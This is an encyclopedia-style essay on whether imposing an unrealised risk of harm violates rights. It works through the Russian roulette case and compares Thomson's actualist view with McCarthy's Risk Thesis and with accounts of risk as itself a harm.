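# Whether probable but unrealised harm can justify restricting risky technologies in rights-based ethics

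## Rights, side constraints and risks that cause no harm

Rights-based ethics is a family of moral theories in which people have rights that limit what others may do to them, even for the sake of a good result. The most familiar of these rights protect people from harm, so others may not kill them, injure them or poison their water. But many activities, such as driving, running a chemical plant or releasing a highly capable AI system, create only a chance of harm. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether imposing such a risk can violate anyone's rights when no harm follows, and whether a government or a bystander may stop someone from imposing it.

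Much of the argument depends on a case from Bowen (2022), *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*. Target is asleep when her housemate, Shooter, comes into the room, points a revolver at her and pulls the trigger in a round of Russian roulette. No bullet fires, and Shooter never plays again. Suppose that the revolver has six chambers and one bullet, and that Target sleeps through the event and never finds out. Her life then goes exactly as it would have gone if Shooter had not come into the room.

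Hardly anyone thinks this clears Shooter. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, identifies features of the case that usually accompany a breach of rights. No amount of fun for Shooter or an audience could justify pulling the trigger. A third party at the door, or Target if she had woken, could justifiably have used even extreme force to stop it. It also seems legitimate to punish Shooter afterwards, perhaps severely, if she has no strong reason or excuse. But it is hard to say which right Shooter breached, since she did not kill Target and so did not violate Target's right not to be killed by her.

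### Rights, constraints and pure risk

The kind of right at issue here is the claim-right. A person has a claim-right when someone else owes her a duty to act, or to refrain from acting, in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry gives the example of an employee, who has a claim that her employer pay her wages. Some claim-rights need no contract and hold against everyone, such as a child's right against abuse. In the roulette case, Shooter wronged Target in particular if she breached a duty she owed to Target. Otherwise, even if Shooter did something she ought not to have done, Target has no more to complain of than the neighbours have.

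A side constraint limits what one may do to a person, even when crossing it would bring about more good or fewer violations overall. Under such a constraint, a sheriff may not hang one innocent man to stop a mob from lynching three people. Constraints need not be absolute. Smith notes that even Robert Nozick, who named them, allowed that one might cross them to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

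A person infringes a right by acting against it, and violates it by doing so without sufficient justification. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) imagines someone who suddenly needs a little of a drug to save his life and takes it from an owner who is away on holiday. He infringes the owner's property right and owes compensation, but he acts permissibly. If he had taken the drug for a small pleasure, like that of a glass of wine, he would have violated the right. Anyone who accepts this distinction can hold that a risky act infringes a right but is still permissible.

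Pure risk imposition means exposing someone to a chance of harm that does not occur and causes no fear or disruption. For example, a driver runs a red light and misses, by a second, a pedestrian who never notices. Philosophers use such cases to separate the risk itself from harms that follow when the victim learns of it. If Shooter confessed at breakfast, Target might become distressed, buy a lock, sleep at friends' houses or move out. Bowen agrees that these might be harms, but they come after the risk and need not come at all. According to Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of the legal philosopher John Oberdiek's work, Oberdiek admits that his case against imposing risk will persuade only if it applies to risk in its purest form, so it cannot rely on the victim's distress.

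### Three senses of risk

The natural estimate of the risk Shooter imposed is one in six, but "risk" can refer to three different quantities, which are equal only in ordinary cases.

Objective chance depends on how the world is, not on what anyone knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) entry gives the example of a grass snake. A person who does not know whether the snake is poisonous is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning because the species has no poison. Evidence-relative probability is the probability supported by the agent's evidence when she acts. For someone who knows nothing about snakes, it may be well above zero. The agent's own belief is the probability she actually assigns, whether or not it is sensible.

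Small changes to the roulette case pull the three apart.

| The revolver | Objective chance of death | On Shooter's evidence | In Shooter's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, with one bullet in six chambers | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Jammed, though nobody knows it | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Working; Shooter loaded it but has talked herself into thinking it a stage prop | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Empty; Shooter has checked it but still fancies that a bullet is left | 0 | close to 0 | 1/6 |

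If risk is measured by objective chance, Shooter imposed no risk with the jammed gun. That is hard to accept, since she did the same thing on the same information as in the ordinary case. If risk is measured by her beliefs, she escapes blame in the "stage prop" case through her own wishful thinking. Both results favour the evidence-relative measure. But Shooter's evidence is a fact about her, and it takes some argument to show how it could make her act a wrong to Target when the gun could not have fired.

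Objective chance is also harder to define than the table suggests. Once the cylinder stops, the bullet is either under the hammer or somewhere else, so by the time someone pulls the trigger, the chance of harm is arguably 1 or 0 even with a working gun. Bowen considers the thought that when a harm occurs, this shows that the risk was 1 all along. He replies that, by the same reasoning, a risk that comes to nothing was really 0, so there would be no pure risks. One way to avoid this problem is to read objective chance as a frequency, the share of cases in which an act of this kind leads to a death. But that frequency depends on whether the act is described as "firing a revolver with one bullet in it" or "firing a jammed revolver". Smith prefers evidential probability, but concedes that he too would need a principled account of how much to include in the description of an act.

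### Wronging someone and preventing the act

Whether Shooter wronged Target is a separate question from whether anyone could justifiably have stopped her, either by force at the bedside or by a law made in advance. Answering yes to one does not imply answering yes to the other.

People are not always entitled to prevent a wrongful act. Smith describes a man who does not want toast but switches on his toaster solely to impose a tiny risk of death by fire on his neighbour. Smith finds it plausible that even this is permissible. Even if it is wrong, the neighbour may not knock the man out, break his fingers or even smash the toaster to stop him. Prevention can also seem legitimate when nobody has done wrong, as when a health officer quarantines a traveller who has caught a dangerous infection through no fault of her own.

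The questions are easy to merge partly because of how philosophers argue. Smith treats the permissibility of force and punishment as defeasible evidence that an act infringes a right. McCarthy, too, starts from the fact that people may sometimes harm someone to prevent her from imposing a risk, and argues that a theory of rights should explain it. The inference is reasonable but can fail, because a bystander has to act before the hammer falls, when she cannot know that the chamber is empty. Perhaps she may intervene because, for all she knows, Target is about to be killed, which would violate Target's right on anybody's view. If so, her permission to grab the gun does not settle whether the harmless click wronged Target. Nozick's question of when a state may prohibit risky acts also concerns prevention, and an answer to it need not settle who has wronged whom.

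Bowen argues that risk is not itself a harm, and he explains how this would complicate moral theory if he is right. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's liberty only where the conduct would harm others. If Shooter's game harms nobody, Mill's principle appears to protect it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's version is looser because it treats preventing harm to others as a sufficient but not necessary ground in favour of a criminal law.

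A second difficulty is how stringent, or weighty, Target's right could be. Many theorists measure a right's stringency by the harm its holder would suffer if others did not respect it, which is why a right against torture outranks a right against a slap. By that measure, a right against a harmless click would have no weight, yet it seems very weighty.

Most theories of self-defence permit defensive harm only in proportion to the harm averted, and in a case of pure risk there is no harm to avert. Shooter would then keep her right against harm, and could apparently fight back against anyone who tried to rescue Target.

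Bowen thinks there are replies to all of these problems. The self-defence problem is much weaker once we consider what the rescuer knows. On her evidence there is a one-in-six chance of a death, which she can weigh against Shooter's broken wrist. The stringency problem is harder to answer, because stringency belongs to the right itself and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. One could measure a right's stringency by the harm threatened, discounted for its probability, but that already gives chances of harm a place in the theory of rights.

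### Why consequentialists do not face the puzzle in this form

Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good or bad their results are, discount in this way from the start. Their usual rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

EU = p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)·u(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of an outcome, u its value, and EU the act's expected utility; the right act is the one with the highest EU. Suppose that Target's death counts as −600 and Shooter's amusement as +1 whichever way the game ends. Roulette then scores (1/6 × −600) + 1 = −99, against 0 for leaving Target alone. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a risk is the same sort of thing as a harm, because it measures both on one scale. In McCarthy's figures, a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as bad as a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm or a certain one-unit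 harm. The method also applies to prevention, once the bad effects of using force are counted.

Consequentialists also have trouble with risk. Some utilitarians judge an act by its actual outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy transport. If nobody reinforces the bridge and it happens to hold, these utilitarians must say that the decision not to reinforce it was right. Expected utility avoids that verdict but leaves no room for special caution about disasters. If all deaths count equally, a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies (0.001 expected deaths) must rank as worse than a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty die (0.0005). Expected utility also leaves no room for a common idea of fairness. It requires exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death rather than a hundred people to a 0.01 chance each,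 since 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1.

A constraint has no such built-in scale. "Do not kill the innocent" bans a kind of act, and pulling the trigger on an empty chamber is not an act of that kind. A defender of the constraint can leave it unchanged and admit that Shooter obeyed it. Or she can extend it to forbid anything that raises the probability of a death, but then she faces the paralysis problem, because the constraint would forbid driving a car in a town where other people live. If she prefers a limit between the two, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she will have to appeal to probabilities or to the size of the benefits, which are not among a duty-based theory's own resources.

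### Three views of the roulette case

On the actualist view, an act infringes a right against harm only if the harm happens, so Shooter did not infringe Target's right against harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson is the best-known philosopher to argue this way. An actualist can still condemn Shooter as reckless and accept that the bystander may take the gun. This report uses the label "actualist" because the literature has no settled name for the position. The position is unrelated to "actualism" about an agent's own future choices. It also differs from the utilitarian scoring of the bridge by its actual outcome, which is not a claim about rights.

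On the ex ante view, an act can wrong people by imposing a risk on them, whatever happens afterwards, so Shooter wronged Target when she pulled the trigger. On the broadest version of this view, which McCarthy calls the Risk Thesis, people have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them.

Contractualists ask whether one could justify to each person affected a principle that permits the risk. Nobody could justify to Target a principle that lets housemates play roulette on her for fun, but contractualists disagree about how to weigh a complaint like hers. Ex ante contractualists, Smith explains, discount it by the level of risk. Others judge ex post, by the harm that somebody actually suffers.

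## The actualist view that only actual harm violates a right

Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of this view starts from unforeseeable harm. In her essay "Imposing Risks", she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. Michael Zimmerman reports in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006) that she held both that she ought not to have caused the death and that turning on the stove was permissible.

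Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, develops the idea with a similar accident. B comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening, through a series of unforeseeable coincidences, this releases a small lightning flash in the house next door, which badly burns his neighbour, A. Thomson holds that B infringed a claim-right of A's even though he was not at fault, because she accepts her Harm Thesis, that people have claims against others that they not cause them harm.

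One of Thomson's reasons for leaving fault out of the thesis is that people sometimes infringe claims blamelessly. Suppose a manufacturer has contracted to supply 100 widgets to each of two companies but, through no fault of his own, can make only 100 in time. He has to infringe one company's claim.

Another reason is that she uses "ought" objectively, so what B ought to do depends on the facts and not on his information. Suppose that onlookers know about the coming flash and B does not. It would be odd if flipping the switch violated A's right only when the onlookers told B what they know.

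Her last argument is weaker. If B had known about the flash and flipped the switch anyway, he would have infringed a claim of A's. Thomson asks how A could have a claim that others not harm him through their fault unless he had a claim that they not harm him at all. But people seem to have claims of this restricted kind. Most people think others owe it to them not to lie, but few think others owe it to them never to say anything false.

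Leaving fault out also has a drawback. Suppose a man says "Hot enough for you?" to his neighbour on a very hot day, and the neighbour is so enraged that he shoots the mailman in the foot. Thomson accepts that the man who made the remark caused the mailman's injury and infringed the mailman's claim.

An actualist doesn't have to accept the Harm Thesis, on which causing harm is sufficient for infringing a claim. On the actualist view, harm is necessary for infringing a right against harm, so an actualist could require fault as well. With or without that requirement, the view doesn't rule out a separate right against risk, so Thomson needs a further argument to do so.

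### Thomson's doubts about a right against risk

Thomson's main case is a near miss. D is clearing his land beside a highway and, not caring where the logs go, throws one into the road. C comes along later, sees the log in time and does not trip. Thomson thinks D acted wrongly, and she concedes that the Risk Thesis would be a boon to moral theorists because it would explain this so simply.

But accepting the Risk Thesis would also increase the number of people whose claims D infringed. C walks along the highway to work every morning, E and F walk there sometimes, and G is in Hong Kong. G might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log, so on the Risk Thesis D infringed a claim of G's, and a claim of everyone else who could have reached the log. Thomson says only that one might well prefer a theory of rights without this result, which makes it a drawback of the thesis and not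 a refutation.

Thomson finds the High-Risk Thesis hard even to state. Its defenders have to say how high a risk must be to count as high, and they have to consider the gravity of the harm as well as its probability. The gravity is fairly simple to assess in roulette, since the harm at stake is death. But C might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck, and she concludes that there is no such thing as *the* size of the risk that D imposed on him.

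McCarthy can answer this last point, because harms discounted by their probability can be added together. If a person faces a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm and a 10% chance of a twenty-unit harm, and cannot suffer both, the two risks together equal a 10% chance of a thirty-unit harm. This lets him measure the risk to C. G's right in Hong Kong is still very slightly infringed, but McCarthy can accept this because he thinks a small benefit is enough to justify a small infringement.

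Thomson instead explains why these acts are wrong without appealing to anyone's claim. She argues elsewhere in the book that an act can be permissible because it makes a benefit probable, even if no benefit follows. By the same reasoning, making a harm probable can make an act impermissible, even if no harm follows. She uses this reasoning to explain why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a man called Smith.

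Thomson explains the log differently, because C was never very likely to be harmed. She thinks D acted wrongly because throwing debris into the highway is illegal. Lawmakers have good reason to forbid it, even though some logs endanger nobody, because the danger to everyone would rise sharply if people were generally allowed to do it. She thinks that if the town had set aside a stretch of highway for dumping, D would have done nothing wrong by throwing a log there, even though C chooses to walk there every day. An actualist can therefore support a law against a risky activity without claiming that each person who breaks it infringes somebody's right.

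### Hurd and Moore on wrongdoing and culpability

The legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore separate wrongdoing, which concerns what a person did, from culpability, which concerns how much she is to blame for it. On their view, the basic norms of a deontological (duty-based) morality forbid doing certain things to people. *Reluctant Pluralist* (Simons 2015), a critical study of Moore's work on negligence, gives the example "Do not unjustifiably harm V". Someone may harm V deliberately, while aware of the danger, or without thinking, and these differences affect how much blame she deserves.

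Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, describe how Anglo-American law grades culpability. The grades, from most to least serious, are intentional wrongdoing, recklessness (consciously taking an unjustifiable risk) and negligence (taking an unreasonable risk without noticing it). Whether a person caused a harm intentionally or recklessly depends on how the harm compares with what she intended or foresaw. If she threw a rock at a man and hit a window instead, she did not break the window intentionally. In this scheme, the risk that a person saw, or should have seen, helps determine how culpable she was for the harm she caused.

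Hurd also argues directly against counting risks as wrongs. *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani, 2017) reports that in *The Deontology of Negligence* (1996) Hurd finds a vicious circle in the claim that a risk of wrong is itself a wrong. For example, if killing is a wrong and risking a wrong is also a wrong, then playing Russian roulette on someone is a wrong. But buying a revolver makes it slightly more likely that the buyer will play roulette, so buying one is also a wrong, and so is saving up to buy one. Under this rule, nobody could say what a wrong is without already using the idea of a wrong.

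This argument doesn't work against every opponent. Someone can hold that people have a right that others not harm them and a second right that others not expose them to a risk of *harm*. If harm means death or physical injury, the definition of the second right isn't circular. McCarthy's Risk Thesis has this form. Placani calls an act wrongful when, on the balance of reasons, one ought not to do it, and argues that some acts of risking harm are wrongful in this sense. Thomson could agree with this, since she allows that an act can be wrong without infringing a claim.

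Simons doubts that Moore can keep risk out of wrongdoing. In a 1984 book, Moore explained negligence by the cost-benefit test associated with the American judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a person is negligent if she omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. For example, a $50 repair that removes a 1% chance of a $100,000 injury prevents an expected loss of $1,000, so it would be negligent to skip it. Moore used the test to determine which acts are permissible, and added the "reasonable person" to determine who is culpable. But if a test of permissibility depends on probabilities, risk is part of what makes an act wrong.

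Hurd may face the same difficulty. In a volume on tort law edited by Postema, Stephen Perry observes that she too understands reasonable care in utilitarian or economic terms, although she calls herself a deontologist.

### Ignorance, loss and the law of negligence

Actualists can also argue that risk is only a measure of ignorance, because after the event the probability of any harm is either 1 or 0, a point Simons also finds in Moore. Anyone who had looked inside Shooter's revolver would have known that Target was safe, and it is hard to see how Shooter's ignorance of this could infringe any of Target's rights.

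This argument covers only some risks. Thomson describes a device that spins a roulette wheel when she presses a button, and fires a bullet only if the ball lands on 23. If the wheel is truly random, even a perfectly informed observer could not predict whether the device will fire. Thomson accepts that such chance can exist, and holds that if the bullet kills Smith, she has caused his death. So her version of the actualist view does not depend on treating risk as ignorance.

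Thomson puts more weight on the absence of any loss. She argues that although people often prefer a certain bruise to a small chance of death, this preference does not make the chance a harm. If it were a harm, the Harm Thesis would forbid exposing people to it. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on Smith, no bullet is under the firing pin, and Smith never learns of the game. Thomson sees no reason to think that the game harmed him. Some defenders of the ex ante view dispute this.

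Even if Thomson is right about Smith, an act can infringe a right without causing a loss. On her own theory, someone who hits a person with a log infringes a claim against bodily intrusion even if the blow does no harm, and a further claim if it does. The absence of loss therefore shows at most that the act did not infringe the right against harm.

The law of negligence seems to favour the actualist, because a claimant must normally prove damage. A careless driver who hits nobody owes no compensation. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), Benjamin Cardozo quoted an old maxim, "Negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do". Hurd and Moore explain that the maxim belongs to a narrower dispute over whether the harm that occurred must be of the kind that made the conduct negligent.

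In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), for instance, a shipowner had failed to provide the separate animal pens that the law required, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The court refused compensation because the law was meant to prevent disease, not loss at sea. Hurd and Moore reject limits of this kind, partly because they let people avoid paying for harms they culpably cause. But both sides are arguing about a harm that has already happened.

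The damage requirement in negligence law is weak evidence that only actual harm violates a right. Negligence suits exist largely to compensate people for losses, so it would make sense to require a loss even if a careless driver infringed the rights of everyone she endangered. Some torts also don't require damage. A landowner, for example, can sue for trespass without proving any.

### Two careless drivers

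Two drivers run the same red light a few minutes apart while reading messages on their phones. Each time, a pedestrian is on the crossing. The first driver kills the pedestrian. The second misses by a metre, and neither he nor the pedestrian notices. On the actualist view, only the first driver violated a pedestrian's right against harm.

Fischer and Ennis, in *Causation and Liability*, discuss *Summers v. Tice*, in which two quail hunters negligently fired towards their companion, Summers. They stood at the same distance from him and used the same kind of gun and shot. One pellet hit Summers in the eye, and nobody could tell whose it was. The courts held both men liable. An actualist has to say that only one of them infringed Summers's right, although they behaved alike. She can still accept the ruling as a rule about proof, because either man could have escaped liability by showing that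 the pellet was not his.

Many people find it unfair that only one of the two drivers wronged a pedestrian, when the drivers differ only in things they didn't control. The actualist can reply that they are equally blameworthy. Luck determines whether there is a victim, just as it determines whether a driver has killed someone, but it doesn't change how badly either of them drove. Thomson's cases also separate fault from infringement. B infringed a claim when he flipped the switch, although he was not at fault, while D was at fault for throwing the log but infringed no claim.

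Thomson is attracted to the idea that people's feelings about the harm they cause support the actualist, but she declines to use it. The philosopher Bernard Williams noticed that people feel acute regret for harm they cause without fault, and that others would think less of them if they did not. Perhaps they feel this way because they have infringed a claim. But Thomson says that if someone left a baby on her doorstep on a cold night and she found it dead in the morning, she would feel terrible, although on her view she infringed no claim of the baby's, because nobody has a claim that others save them. She adds that a man whose light switch had narrowly missed burning his neighbour would shudder too. The second driver would probably do the same if he ever found out how close he had come.

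The reply that the drivers are equally blameworthy is strongest if both saw the danger and drove on, and weaker if they failed to notice the light. In *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011), Moore and Hurd call negligence a problematic basis for blame because the careless person never chose to cause harm or even to risk it. They examine several other grounds for blaming her, such as her failure to use her capacity to notice the danger, or a character defect that explains the failure. According to Simons, they conclude that several types of negligence are sometimes blameworthy.

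Hurd (2016) is more sceptical. In *The Innocence of Negligence*, she challenges theorists who think that tort law redresses culpable wrongs either to press for the law to require genuine culpability or to defend making people pay for losses they voluntarily caused, "however innocently". If inattentive drivers are innocent, the second driver neither violated a right nor deserves blame. An actualist could then say only, as Thomson does, that he ought not to have driven as he did.

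### Deciding without knowing the outcome

Thomson claims that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. Zimmerman begins his objection by arguing that these claims cannot both be true. She caused the death by turning on the stove, so turning it on could hardly have been permissible if she ought not to have caused the death. He keeps the first claim and concludes that the second is false.

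In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson adopts the opposite solution. She accepts that a claim against an outcome extends to any act that would bring it about, and she says that B ought not to flip the switch. This removes the inconsistency, but it means that B ought not to have done what any sensible person in his position would have done.

An objective "ought" is also hard to use. In other work, Zimmerman discusses a doctor choosing between three drugs. Drug B would partially cure the patient, an outcome worth 40. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely, worth 50, and the other would kill him, worth −100, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If the odds are even, giving either A or C has an expected value of −25. Zimmerman expects everyone to agree that she should give drug B, even though she knows it is not the best of the three. If she tried to do only what is best given all the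 facts, she would never give it.

Oberdiek raises a related objection to Thomson. According to Jotwell, he argues that moral norms must guide action, so a person's duties must reflect what she can reasonably find out before she acts. A right only against harm would forbid Shooter to fire if the bullet is under the hammer, but she does not know where it is.

The actualist can answer that what makes an act wrong differs from how a person should decide what to do. A diagnosis is correct if the patient has the disease, but the doctor has to reach it from symptoms and tests. Similarly, whether an act violates the right against harm depends on whether harm results, but an agent who cannot foresee the outcome should use her evidence to judge how likely a violation is. If she takes the right seriously, that judgement will keep her from firing a revolver at a sleeping housemate for fun.

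This answers the complaint about guidance, but it adds a second norm, against running too great a risk of infringing others' rights. The actualist then has to say whether people owe it to those they endanger to follow this norm. If they do, those people have a claim against risk after all. If they don't, the norm can still guide Shooter's decision, but Target has no special standing to complain when Shooter ignores it.

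### What follows for the roulette player

Thomson takes the second option. She imagines playing roulette on Smith and says the act is wrong because it imposes a high risk of harm on him and nothing in the circumstances justifies it. She adds that we can explain the wrong this way without appealing to any claim Smith holds.

The explanation fits badly with Thomson's objective "ought". She measures the risk by dividing the number of bullets by the number of chambers, but an onlooker who has seen that the chamber is empty knows that pulling the trigger will do no harm. If it is odd for onlookers to say that B's obligations depend on what they tell him, it should be equally odd here. Yet once everyone knows that the chamber is empty, the reason against pulling the trigger seems to disappear. The device with the spinning wheel avoids this problem because the outcome is still open when the button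 is pressed. With an ordinary revolver, Thomson seems to need an evidence-relative "ought" to explain why the act was wrong.

Shooter might still have infringed some other right. If she pressed the barrel against Target's head, she infringed Target's claim against bodily intrusion. But Thomson also ties a claim's stringency to how much worse off its infringement makes the holder, and this touch did not make Target worse off. Shooter's breach would then be no more serious than touching Target's head with a spoon.

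On the actualist view, Shooter may still be as blameworthy as a player whose gun went off. Thomson also refers to Target in explaining the wrong, since Shooter imposed the risk on her. This does not show that Shooter owed it to her not to play. Someone who slashes a painting in a museum acts wrongly because of what he does to the painting, but he does not owe the painting anything.

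## The ex ante view that people have a right not to be put at risk

If Shooter owed it to Target not to play, then Shooter breached a right of Target's by pulling the trigger, whether or not the gun went off. The Risk Thesis supplies such a right, one against any imposed risk of harm. McCarthy points out that two people could agree about which acts are permissible in every possible situation and still disagree about which rights people have, because they disagree about which rights best explain those verdicts. He therefore defends the thesis by collecting facts about risky acts that most people accept and asking which rights would explain them.

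### McCarthy's case for the Risk Thesis

People may drive to work through a town, but they may speed only for a strong reason, such as getting a critically injured passenger to hospital, and almost nothing justifies exposing a stranger to high levels of radiation. McCarthy derives these judgements from two ideas he finds in Thomson: rights are not absolute, and infringing one is permissible if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on its holder. If death counts as 600 units before discounting for probability, a man whose Sunday drive imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road, burdens Jones by 0.0006 units. The pleasure of the drive easily outweighs this burden. Shooter's game burdens Target by 100 units, which is far too much for Shooter's fun to outweigh.

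But suppose the man gets the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber revolver. The burden and the benefit are the same as before, yet many people think the game is wrong. McCarthy replies that the driver only foresees the risk while the player intends it, and that an intended infringement may be harder to justify. This reply relies on the Risk Thesis, because if a one-in-a-million risk infringed nobody's right, there would be no infringement for the player to intend.

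Consent is better evidence for a right against risk. A researcher may expose a volunteer to radiation if she agrees, but not otherwise, which makes sense if she has a right against the risk and can waive it. (McCarthy adds that drivers need not ask everyone they pass, because finding and asking them all would be too onerous.) An actualist can say that the volunteer waives her right against the harm, in case it occurs. But if the researcher secretly exposes someone who never falls ill, then on the actualist view he has infringed no right of hers against harm. Most people would think she has more grounds for complaint than anyone else, and the Risk Thesis explains why.

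McCarthy also appeals to self-defence. Rudeness is often wrong, but nobody may use force to stop it, so wrongness alone does not make force permissible. He suggests that the act must also infringe a right. This part of his case is weaker, since a bystander's fear that someone will be killed may be enough to justify force.

The thesis seems to imply that drivers owe money to everyone they pass, which they do not, because people who infringe a right usually owe its holder compensation, even when they act permissibly. McCarthy answers that a guarantee to repay any loss can itself be compensation. Suppose a man exposes his neighbour to a one-in-ten risk of losing $100, and must repay the $100 if the loss occurs. The neighbour ends up no worse off either way, so the guarantee compensates him for bearing the risk, just as $10 in advance would if he is neutral about risk. McCarthy calls this the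 Natural Lottery Rule, and it requires payment only when harm occurs, so nobody has to work out the probability. The rule does little for Target, however, because she cannot be compensated if she dies.

The rule also leads McCarthy to deny that people have a separate right against harm. If they had both a right against risk and a right against harm, anyone who suffered a harm would seem to be owed compensation twice. In his view, knowingly harming someone is just imposing a risk on her with a probability of 1. It follows that the driver who killed a pedestrian at the red light and the driver who missed one infringed the same right to the same degree.

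McCarthy could accept the Risk Thesis and still keep the right against harm, because one payment can satisfy two claims. A courier who promises to deliver a vase safely and then carelessly smashes it breaks his promise to the owner and damages her property, but he owes her the price of only one vase. McCarthy's deeper reason for dropping the right against harm is his assumption that the permissibility of an act depends on its expected consequences, not its actual ones. He defends this assumption elsewhere but grants that the opposite view has a lot in its favour. Thomson would reject the assumption, since she uses "ought" objectively.

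### What the right might protect

By McCarthy's measure, Target was worse off *prospectively* when Shooter pulled the trigger. But by breakfast she has lost nothing, which raises the question of what her right was protecting. Several philosophers answer that the risk itself damaged some interest of hers. If so, the actualist is wrong even on her own terms, because Shooter did cause a harm. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe examines how Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Placani defend this idea. All three follow Feinberg in defining a harm as a setback to someone's legitimate interests, but they disagree about which interest a risk sets back.

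Other things being equal, people prefer not to face a chance of harm, and the legal philosopher Finkelstein argues that thwarting this preference lowers their welfare. Her argument applies even to someone who is asleep, because people keep their preferences while they sleep.

Critics ask which preferences count. If a person's actual preferences count, risk harms only those who happen to mind it. If her fully informed preferences count, Target would have no reason to object, because she would know that the chamber was empty. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can escape this dilemma by asking what Target would want if she knew everything about the gun except how the game would end.

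His own objection is that people want to avoid risk only as a means to something else. In his example, Dan wants snow in the mountains only so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never goes, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, Target wants to avoid risk because she wants to avoid injury, and she was not injured. Some people may want to avoid risk for its own sake, and on Finkelstein's account Shooter would harm them. But the wrong of playing roulette on a sleeping person can hardly depend on whether she has this unusual desire.

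Oberdiek appeals to autonomy, which he thinks requires a sufficient range of acceptable options. If someone lays a trap on a path, people who never go that way still lose the option of walking there safely. He says the same of a bullet that narrowly misses an unsuspecting person's head. One move to the left would have killed the person, who therefore had less freedom to move safely.

Oberdiek's account fits traps and dangerous roads well, because they limit where people can go. It fits the roulette case badly, because Target is asleep and it is hard to name an option that the click took away. She could have lost all her future choices, but Bowen replies that this put her autonomy at risk without reducing it. Placani imagines someone firing at a person in a coma, who has no choices for the shot to restrict. She also doubts that Oberdiek identifies the right complaint even when the victim is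 awake. Someone who survives an attempted murder would object that another person tried to kill her, rather than that it had become unsafe to move to the left.

Maria Ferretti appeals to freedom more broadly. According to Bowen, she thinks imposing a risk on people fails to respect them as moral agents because it reduces their overall freedom. This helps a little with Target, who could become less free without noticing. But after the click, Target can still do everything she could do before. Ferretti would have to say that the mere chance of losing options made Target less free, which is close to the claim Bowen rejects in Oberdiek.

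Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm think that imposing a risk on someone can be wrong because it exercises dominating power over them. This account fits the roulette case better, since Shooter made Target's survival depend on a game in which Target had no say, and since it does not require Target to be awake or to lose anything. But it seems to leave out a lot of ordinary carelessness. A driver reading his phone does not obviously dominate a pedestrian he never sees, though he endangers her. Shooter also had Target in her power as soon as she stood by the bed with a loaded revolver, so domination alone doesn't explain why pulling the trigger was so much worse than standing there.

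Placani appeals to dignity, arguing that someone who makes a harm more likely in order to bring it about treats the victim as a target, and so sets back the victim's interest in being treated as a moral equal. In one of her examples, a woman aims a gun at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but a car blocks the daughter's view, and Placani thinks the mother is already worse off.

Placani distinguishes between pursuing a harm and pursuing a risk, so roulette played for fun falls outside the cases she sets out to explain. Her example of pursuing a risk is Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag race course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. Shooter is more like Martin than like the daughter with the gun. Placani says that reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but she does not try to determine which ones do.

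Bowen objects that her account gets the explanation backwards. He argues that endangering someone is disrespectful because people have a duty not to endanger each other, so the disrespect cannot be the source of that duty. He also finds it strange that, on this account, an unjustified risk would harm its victim while an equal but justified one would not, since a punch in justified self-defence still hurts the attacker.

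### Is risk ever a harm?

Rowe argues that these accounts fail for objective risk and also for subjective risk, which depends on someone's beliefs or evidence.

For subjective risk, Rowe imagines that Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who is enjoying the weather on a park bench. She means to kill him and reasonably believes that she has loaded one live round, but the round is a blank, so Adam would have been unhurt even if the gun had fired. The one-in-six chance of his death exists only in Beth's mind, and Rowe argues that her belief cannot set back any interest of Adam's. This counts against Oberdiek in particular, who measures risk by the evidence of a reasonable person.

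In the case of objective risk, Beth uses a lottery machine with twenty balls, which fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. Rowe asks when the harm to Adam would begin. There is no risk before Beth starts the machine, and the outcome is settled once a ball is drawn, so the harm would have to occur while the balls are tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that number 13 will not come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who heard this prediction would pay nothing to stop the machine, though she would have a reason to pay if the tumbling balls were themselves harming Adam.

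This second argument works only if someone could predict the result. If the device is truly random, like the roulette wheel in Thomson's example, nobody could give the guardian a reliable forecast, and she would pay to have it switched off. But she would be paying to keep Adam from being shot, which doesn't show that the spin is an additional injury.

Bowen raises an objection that applies however we measure risk. Suppose Threatener exposes one person to a 0.5 chance of an electric shock and another to a 0.25 chance, and the shock is a harm of 100 units. If risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, the first person suffers 50 units of harm and the second suffers 25, even if neither gets a shock. If both get one, their totals are 150 and 125. But it seems clear that they have suffered the same harm. It would be even odder to say that one of two people struck by lightning suffered more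 because she had been more likely to be struck.

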